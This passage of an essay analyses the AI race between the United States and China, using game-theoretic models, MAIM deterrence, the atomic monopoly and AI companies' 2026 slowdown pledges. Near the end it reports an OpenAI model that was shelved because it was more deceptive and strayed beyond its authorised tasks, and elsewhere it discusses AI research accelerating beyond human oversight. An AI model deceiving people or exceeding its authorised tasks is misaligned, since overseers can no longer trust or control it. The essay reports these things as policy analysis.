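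Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is greater by Δ. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can barely overtake by taking care *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the follower *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take care Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and half the enmity, it is 40%.

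In this model, a larger lead makes the outcome safer, but so does less hostility, so a policy that widens the lead by antagonising the rival may not make it any safer. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related objection in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, warning that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. He also cites Armstrong's work to question whether a large American lead is safer at all, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams rather than the distance between them, so it doesn't really support him.

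The present American lead of four to nine months may also be too short for the safety work needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make them behave as intended. Even if American companies used their whole lead for safety work, they would have less time than Amodei asks for and no lead left for bargaining or defence. Amodei proposes that companies and governments slow down together while the United States keeps its chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explicitly rejects rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, although he insists that authoritarian states must not get there first.

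The table sets out what each argument for racing needs.

| Argument | Kind of winning it needs | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies should set the rules for AI | A lasting lead | Other countries follow the most capable supplier, even if a rival is cheaper |
| A lead protects against Chinese attacks | A lasting lead | Defenders repair weaknesses before the rival can exploit them |
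| A lead buys time for safety | A lead longer than the safety work takes | The leader actually slows down |
| Nothing matters if China pulls away | None, as long as China gains no decisive strategic advantage | Such an advantage is possible |
| The winner can end the contest | A decisive strategic advantage | The winner is able and willing to use it |

### How a few months could become a large gap

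The argument that a lead as short as seven months could be enough to dominate others depends on AI speeding up AI research. Researchers at the leading company use their best model to write code, run experiments and find better training methods. This work produces a better model, which speeds up the next round of research. If the process goes far enough, AI systems do most of the research, and progress no longer depends on how fast people can work.

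Let *A*(*t*) be the leader's capability at time *t*, and suppose the rival follows the same path *L* months later. The rival's capability is then *A*(*t* − *L*), so the gap is *A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*), or roughly *L* multiplied by the leader's current speed of progress. If AI makes research ten times faster, a lead that stays at seven months comes to represent 70 months of progress at the old speed, or nearly six years. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same tenfold figure, which would mean a decade of progress every year, according to *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

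The lead in months could also grow if the follower got a smaller boost. Automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments, and China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States. Suppose research speeds up tenfold in America but only fivefold in China once each reaches the same threshold. When China reaches it, seven months late, the American companies have already made 70 months' worth of progress past it at the old pace. China needs another 14 months to make the same progress, so its lag doubles to 14 months. Anthropic has this kind of process in mind when it argues that a compute advantage compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

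Ord expects progress to speed up, continue for a while at the higher rate and then level off, because some improvements will remain slow. A better program for giving a model its instructions and tools takes seconds to make, but a better method of basic training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The time needed to train each new generation of models probably can't fall to zero either. As progress levels off, the leader slows down while the follower keeps improving, so the gap shrinks towards zero. If Ord is right, a seven-month lead could produce a period of great superiority that ends by itself, and a leader who wanted to make it permanent would have to act during that period.

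Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He runs Anthropic, which sells AI, but he was using the claim to argue for a slowdown that would cost the company money, so it deserves some weight. Public measurements show no runaway lead so far, though they leave out unreleased models.

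Even a very large gap in capability must be turned into real-world power before it can affect the outcome. In ChinAI, Ding argues that this usually takes far longer than Anthropic supposes. His research found that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He also points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's paper now predicts it by 2028. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint to invent AGI.

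History is a less certain guide here than Ding allows, because AGI, unlike electricity, could help engineers install it. The speed of adoption probably depends on the use. A hacking unit can use a model that finds software flaws on the day it arrives, while a better submarine design still needs a shipyard. A decisive strategic advantage over China would also require a very reliable way to counter its several hundred nuclear warheads, since a few survivors could destroy American cities. Software might provide cyber power within weeks, but using it to gain safe control over another nuclear state is far harder.

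### How followers catch up

A follower can narrow the gap using methods that are not open to the leader. Theft is the most direct. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product without paying for the research, and needs only enough chips to run it. Distillation is slower and less complete, but it requires only access to the model's answers. Published research and open-weight models help everybody, and employees take what they know to new employers.

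The first country to build AGI would also show other governments that it is possible and roughly which approach works. Until then, each government must decide whether to spend enormous sums on something that may not work. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, expect that as powerful models become more accessible, being first will matter less and more will depend on which country uses them best.

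Companies could block some of these routes by keeping their best models to themselves. Nobody can distil a model without access to its answers, and good security makes theft harder. But the American strategy calls for selling AI to the world, and every new customer is a possible route for copying. A company that withholds its models also gives up the revenue that pays for its chips. Copying can keep a rival close for years, but a follower that depends on the leader's answers will tend to stay somewhat behind.

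If followers can stay close, supporters of the race need to say what the leader should do with a lead of a few months or years. The essayist Gwern Branwen puts this question to them in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. In Gwern's scenario, the United States gets AGI a year before China, and Xi declares a national emergency and orders a crash programme, so the American victory starts the race it was supposed to settle. The United States could spend the year sabotaging Chinese AI, or ask the United Nations to ban rival projects and enforce the ban with air strikes. It could license the technology to China to placate it, or enjoy the economic growth and wait for the Chinese AGIs to arrive. Gwern asks supporters to explain why their chosen plan would really happen, when governments tend to settle for an easier stopgap, and argues that "ask the AGIs" is not a plan if the country is unwilling to do anything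 that would work.

Anthropic has a partial answer, since it never promised that a lead would end the contest. A lead would attract allies, and the alliance would give Washington more to bargain with. Even a lead of a few months can also give defenders a head start, without requiring dominance over anyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before any rival had an equivalent, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. By the time a Chinese model can find those flaws, they will have been fixed.

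A lead helps only against dangers that have a defence. Steven Adler, who worked on AGI readiness at OpenAI, pointed out in 2025 that some capabilities are dangerous in a rival's hands even if one's own are better. If Chinese AI could disrupt the command of American nuclear forces even a small percentage of the time, it would be little comfort that American AI could disrupt China's more reliably. The danger depends on whether China reaches a certain threshold at all. Adler concluded that the United States would have to contain China by stopping it from ever reaching that threshold, and would also have to verify that it had given up trying. China has the same interest in containing the United States.

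This makes winning much harder than the usual account suggests. China would have to permanently give up a technology that the United States kept, and accept American inspections to prove it. Adler thought that this might take a dominant lead. The winner would also need almost the same verification methods as two countries that agree to stop, because in both cases someone has to confirm that advanced AI is not being built. Adler found that researchers had done very little to develop these methods, which could also support an agreement before anyone had won.

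### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States once had a monopoly on another revolutionary technology, the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Four years would be a very long lead in AI.

American officials disagreed beforehand about how long a lead in atomic weapons would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, thought that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need as many as 20 years. He based this partly on control of a scarce input, uranium. The United States and Britain had been quietly buying up the world's known high-grade ore. Soviet geologists then found uranium in Central Asia, and the Red Army controlled mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany.

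The Soviet Union used much the same shortcuts that worry American AI companies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how the bomb was developed, and a Russian translation soon followed. Most importantly, Stalin knew that the bomb worked. Two weeks after Hiroshima he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of an emergency programme that had priority for the country's resources.

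The American atomic monopoly gave Washington little control over events while it lasted. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and it defeated the blockade with an airlift of food and coal. It had only nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. The monopoly may well have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, which would be an important benefit, but it did not make Stalin give up territory or stop developing his own bomb.

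The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* treats this as the only plan that could, in theory, have kept American supremacy for good, but says it was never going to happen. In 1950 an official review of American strategy, NSC 68, considered preventive war and rejected it. Later, even a large advantage in numbers did not restore American control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union, but its air commanders could not promise President Kennedy that a strike would destroy every missile in Cuba, which is Adler's point about small percentages. Kennedy chose to blockade the island and negotiate a deal.

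Unlike a bomb, AI may widen its owner's lead by helping to design its successor. Its owner could also use it every day, in most kinds of work, without killing anyone, so the reluctance that kept the bombs in storage would be weaker. Advanced chips may also be harder to replace than uranium, which a country can find by searching for ore. But a stolen model runs as soon as somebody loads it onto enough chips, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had to build reactors and factories. The nuclear monopoly shows that a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever built did not give a decisive strategic advantage to a government unwilling to use it for conquest, though one case can't rule out such an advantage from AI.

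### Would a rival let it happen?

So far the rival has only tried to catch up, but a country that expected to lose everything might try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

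They reason that a rival may be at the leader's mercy if the leader builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, and that everyone is in danger if the leader loses control. Either way the rival's survival is at stake, so it will act to disable the project before completion, by anything from covert interference to open attack. The leader knows this and holds back. The result is a standoff in which neither country dares to try for dominance.

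MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave like this whether or not anyone recommends it. It is also advice to governments to accept the standoff and make it stable, while also keeping chips away from terrorists and staying competitive. If the prediction is right, nobody can calmly use a lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the rival has most reason to attack in the last stretch of the race.

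For the standoff to hold, each side must see what the other is building and recognise the dangerous stage before it has passed. Each must be able to damage the other's project enough that it can't quickly recover. The threat must also be believable, so attacking must look less dangerous to the attacker than letting the project finish. And a side that holds back must trust that it won't be attacked anyway.

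Researchers at RAND doubt nearly all of this. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early critique, and Michael Mazarr restated its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

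It would also be hard to tell when a red line had been crossed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there would be no obvious moment to strike. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war. The threat of attack might also encourage countries to race faster, since one that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first and each could always retaliate.

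Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own, too fast for people to keep up. This is a better marker than any level of intelligence because it is an activity, which spies or inspectors might detect. They also argue that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets. To limit escalation, they recommend that governments say in advance how they would respond at each stage, build data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics that deterrence remains the best option. They argued that states have often deterred each other without a perfectly clear red line, and that a rival facing superintelligence would be tempted to interfere whatever doctrine its government had adopted.

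The last of these replies is the most persuasive. Leaving MAIM out of official policy would not remove the temptation. The reply on red lines is weaker after the events of 2026. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. If states were prepared to defend that line, one would expect warnings. Beijing has made no public threat against American data centres, and instead agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Perhaps Chinese officials don't believe the claims, or think the dangerous stage is still some way off. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. MAIM can't deter much until both governments share a sense of danger.

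*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the most recent proposal related to MAIM, tries to fix MAIM's instability through an agreement. In its scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately make it possible for each country to destroy the others' compute. That threat then enforces a bargain everyone has accepted, and nobody has to guess where the red line is. This is more stable than a standoff without agreed terms, but countries able to agree on so much would already have solved most of the problem.

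Mazarr instead proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make such attacks pointless. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely, stay level with it, and spread out and protect its own data centres and other vital systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, give similar advice and say their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. Mazarr assumes that no sudden leap will give one side total superiority, whereas Frelinger and Mueller recommend their measures whatever path AGI development takes. If a tenfold acceleration did turn a seven-month lead into the equivalent of six years, staying level might be impossible and protecting data centres might not help much.

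### RAND's advice to keep options open

Nobody knows yet which of these views is right. A longer RAND strategy paper, which Clark summarised in September 2026, is based on that uncertainty. Under its "Freedom of Action" strategy, the United States would not commit to winning, stopping or sharing AI. The government would spend money now so that it could still choose later.

The choice would depend on five things that are uncertain today. The first is whether a country can gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the United States could gain and keep one, going alone may be sensible, but if AI spreads too easily, no country will be able to dictate terms. The second is how close AI is to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits. The closer it is, the stronger the case for buying time. The other three are whether people and advanced AI can live together stably, whether countries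 can agree to hold back, and whether one country can suppress another's programme by controlling technology.

RAND sorts the possible strategies into seven types. Under "dominance", the United States leads and suppresses its rivals. Under "co-development", it builds safe superintelligence together with China, with shared computing power and verification. A "moratorium" would be a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds. "Deterrence" is fairer than MAIM in that the United States stops its own most advanced work, but harsher in that it then prevents other countries from continuing, destroying their programmes if necessary. "Acceleration" trusts markets and rapid trial and error to produce safety. "Preparedness" relies on voluntary commitments, gradual release and incident reporting. If everything else failed, "continuity of society" would set up protected, self-sufficient settlements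 so that some people kept control of their lives.

Most of the spending RAND recommends would be useful under several of these. It includes research on AI safety, better knowledge of AI systems and compute at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans. It also covers reform of the security agencies and help for citizens and firms to adapt to AI. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

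Keeping options open is easy to recommend because it postpones the argument, but some options will expire. If AI research comes to need fewer people and less compute, a halt will become harder to verify each year. A country that races in the meantime may also lead its rival to race, which would rule out co-development. Verification is perhaps the clearest case for spending early, because methods must be developed before inspectors can use them. The United States would need those methods whether it had beaten China and wanted to contain it, or had agreed with China that neither would go further.

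## Does competition make AGI impossible to stop?

Many people who work on AI think competition makes AGI impossible to stop, even if stopping would be wise. They argue that each developer gains by advancing, whatever the others do, and that no developer can bind the rest. If both premises are true, every developer will advance, including those that would prefer everybody to stop. The argument applies to countries as well as companies. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to the American labs, reporting that their leaders thought progress might soon have to slow but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

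A company or country probably can't stop AGI by stopping alone. People often fail to separate this from the much stronger conclusion that nobody can stop it, even by acting together. Whether the stronger conclusion is true depends on how bad the competitors think a catastrophe would be.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to stop or advance. A assigns a value of 10 to winning the race, 6 to both stopping, and 0 to losing. If both advance, they are equally likely to win. If either advances, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that hits both.

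Suppose also that A considers a catastrophe less bad than losing the race and values it at 4. If A advances alone, it has an even chance of getting 10 or 4, which averages 7. The table shows A's average result in each case, first when A values a catastrophe at 4 and then when A considers it as bad as losing the race. B's results mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's result if a catastrophe is worth 4 | A's result if a catastrophe is worth 0 |
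|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Stop | 7 | 5 |
| Stop | Stop | 6 | 6 |
| Advance | Advance | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop | Advance | 2 | 0 |

When a catastrophe is worth 4, A does better by advancing whether B stops (7 against 6) or advances (4.5 against 2). B reasons in the same way, so both advance and get 4.5, although both could have had 6 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two play only once, neither can trust the other's promise to stop unless somebody enforces it.

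When a catastrophe is as bad as losing, A's best choice depends on B. If B stops, A should stop too (a payoff of 6 rather than 5), and if B advances, A should advance (2.5 rather than 0). This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side gains by changing course alone. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With these payoffs, A should stop if it is more than about 71% sure that B will.

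The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the inevitability argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as losing, the game is a stag hunt only when the chance of catastrophe is above 40%. If a catastrophe is far worse than losing, say −30, the game is a stag hunt whenever that chance is above 10%. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI fits the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who fears extinction more than Chinese dominance is more likely to be in a stag hunt.

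But both sides have to see the game this way. If B thinks the danger is small, B will advance no matter what A does, and A will then advance too. American executives' fear of AI therefore does little to bring about mutual restraint unless Chinese developers and officials share that fear and each side knows the other is afraid.

### Can racers know too much about each other?

Even if restraint depends on expectations, the best-known model of an AI race suggests that the two sides may not be better off learning more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model, in which a team's care makes its AI safer but slows the team down. It compares races that differ in how much the teams know.

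There are *n* teams, each with a random capability between 0 and µ, so a large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. As before, *s* is a team's level of care, *e* is the enmity between teams, and the team with the highest capability minus care wins.

If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same care. Each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of disaster, and the two balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full care if that is more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it takes care *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone knows everything, the leader's care is again its lead divided by the enmity, and the danger is greatest when the top two teams are level. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

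| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, each increase in knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The last row differs because skill matters little there and the teams are less hostile, so teams that know only their own capability are mostly weak and reckless, and learning their rivals' capabilities makes them somewhat safer. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but no government could arrange it.

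This apparent case against the United States and China monitoring each other comes from a model in which the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and lets luck play a part. In its model, state *i* beats state *j* with probability σ(*m*(*kᵢ* − *kⱼ*)), where *k* is a state's capability minus its care, σ is the logistic function, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is low, a state that is behind can still win by luck, so a state gains little by taking less care.

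When two states learn about each other, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and sacrifice safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the drop in competition is the larger effect unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 6. At that level, a performance advantage of only 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

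They illustrate the two effects with history. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly when it and the United States were nearly even, and the United States rushed to respond. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the space race carried little risk of a shared disaster.

The effect of monitoring rivals' AI capabilities depends on whether a small lead would be decisive. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as Jeffrey Ding expects, a small lead wouldn't matter much, and knowing more about each other's progress should calm the race. But if automated research could turn a lead of a few months into one of years, news that China had caught up might make the race faster.

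A larger gap isn't always safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies when a state that is behind uses a risky technology before learning to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a large gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile and lowers it when they aren't. If that is right, policies that hold China back could make it more reckless, especially if relations get worse.

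### Knowing whether the other side has stopped

In these models of information, each side decides only once how careful to be and cannot respond to the other. Real companies can watch a rival for months and change course. They most need to know whether the rival has stopped, which is different from knowing how capable it is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race must end by the point where the monthly risk of disaster equals the percentage gain in profit from another month's progress. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If the delay in seeing a rival stop is long enough, this reasoning fails,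 and both firms may race until disaster comes.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a simplified version of their model, where firms with very little trust always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race endlessly.

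At moderate levels of trust, faster news about whether the other firm has stopped does not always help. With faster news, each firm loses less by waiting for proof, so it may prefer to stop second. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse before a larger one made them better. The lesson Clark draws from this in *Import AI 468*, "trust, but verify", leaves out the possibility that a modest improvement does harm.

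A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and there is danger only while the best AI is ahead of it. "Pacing" means keeping the best AI level with safety. The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead:

- If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its plan), and firms that are level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing.
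- If the danger is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower boundary is *g*′(α − β) and the upper one is *g*′α, where *g*′ is how much faster a racing firm advances than safety does, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower boundary, the firms earn more if both race than if both pace, even after allowing for disaster, so they have no reason to cooperate. In the moderate range between the boundaries, both would be better off pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to.

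In one worked example from this range, two evenly matched firms that slow down together each get a value of 0.40 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.345 if they race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down against a rival that will race regardless, and 0.345 if it races too. The difference is small, but a firm interested only in profit will still race.

Secret models make pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose the safe pace is half the racing pace and companies keep models internal for six months before release. A firm that cheats will then be three months ahead when its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though two governments would find it much harder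 to accept each other's evaluators than two companies in the same country.

Both papers assume that the firms know how large the danger is and agree about it. Real developers don't know and don't agree. This is a serious limitation, because a firm that underestimates the danger may think it is in the range where only racing makes sense.

Rivals may also be able to reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side would lose more by leaving than by staying. It would make sense if Beijing mainly wants AI for its factories, but it is hard to reconcile with American efforts to stop China from copying American technology.

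### How much can one company achieve?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer could reduce the danger by slowing down alone, which the models discussed so far do not. In its model, three labs compete during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

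If the labs race, they use 50% of their compute for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they use only 0.06% and finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If only one lab keeps to 0.06%, the others cut their shares from 50% to just 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

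A lab acting alone has little incentive to slow down because it bears only a third of the danger its speed adds but gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning. In the racing equilibrium, a lab will accept another month's delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.083. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. More competitors usually make the problem worse, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four.

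These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2040*, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would use half their compute for research. When Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe under racing, the common rule lowered it to about 4%. The rule still reduces the risk, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumptions. A rule that cuts capability research nearly to zero would also be very hard to get. If the rule is allowed to delay completion by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe in the main case is still 47%.

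Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed, so in the model the labs still have the same incentive to race. Its audits could still help. If all three labs raised the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would partly offset the gain by racing harder.

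Publishing research would do more in theory. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. *AI 2040* proposes something similar between countries. But Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, and an American lab that published everything would also give China its findings.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

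People do not always behave as equilibrium models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

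Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took as many risks with a maximum of 90% as with 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high.

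The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The effect seems to disappear or reverse after a player has just chosen Unsafe.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that people race partly in response to what the other side does. This is encouraging, because people who copy a rival's risks may also copy its restraint. But in the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas the risk of a shared catastrophe could make real competitors prefer to stop together. The players also were not running companies with billions of dollars at stake.

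### What AI companies did in 2026

The leaders of the main American labs have repeatedly said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

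In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

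These statements suggest that the companies would prefer everybody to slow down, but they don't show which game the companies are in. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather both stop than both race, and would sincerely say so. The games differ in whether a company would keep its word when it could gain by cheating. The statements also don't bind the companies to anything, and Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have hoped to avoid a harsher crackdown by Congress. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season ploy.

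On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No agreement required OpenAI to shelve the model, and its competitors were still selling their own.

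That contradicts the premise that a developer always gains by advancing, at least if advancing includes releasing every model it builds. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also delayed only a release, which is much easier than stopping the research behind it. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a danger, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait. The case shows that a company can refuse to release a particular model, but it is only weak evidence that a company would give up its place in the race.

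Even if every American company slowed down, competition from China would limit the delay. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over the Chinese projects, because a longer delay would let those projects pull ahead. With the public lead at four to nine months, this would allow a one-off delay of less than a year. The possible delay may be somewhat longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and might slow down too if those models improved more slowly. But Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude in China, and American companies cannot safely assume that one will follow.

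### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Anyone who claims that nobody can stop a profitable technology also has to account for the technologies that people have held back. The research group AI Impacts studied three: human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines faster; geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as reflecting sunlight; and nuclear power. The group estimated the total value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. Social norms and regulation still discouraged or slowed all three, and scientists had a great deal of influence early in a technology's development.

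These cases undermine the idea that a large payoff makes a technology inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about competition. The benefits of geoengineering would go to the whole world, so no company or country could keep most of them. American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear plants for decades after the late 1970s, but France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is now building reactors faster than any other country. American reluctance slowed nuclear power at home without stopping it abroad, as one would expect if no country can stop a useful technology alone.

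Editing the genes of human embryos is a closer comparison with AI, because a country might hope to gain an advantage by allowing it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned this, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His work had given China a lead of sorts, and no treaty with the United States required China to punish him. But gene editing would take decades to give a country any advantage, and a rival could watch it happen. Governments expect AI to affect hacking and warfare much sooner, so they have less time to see whether others are holding back.

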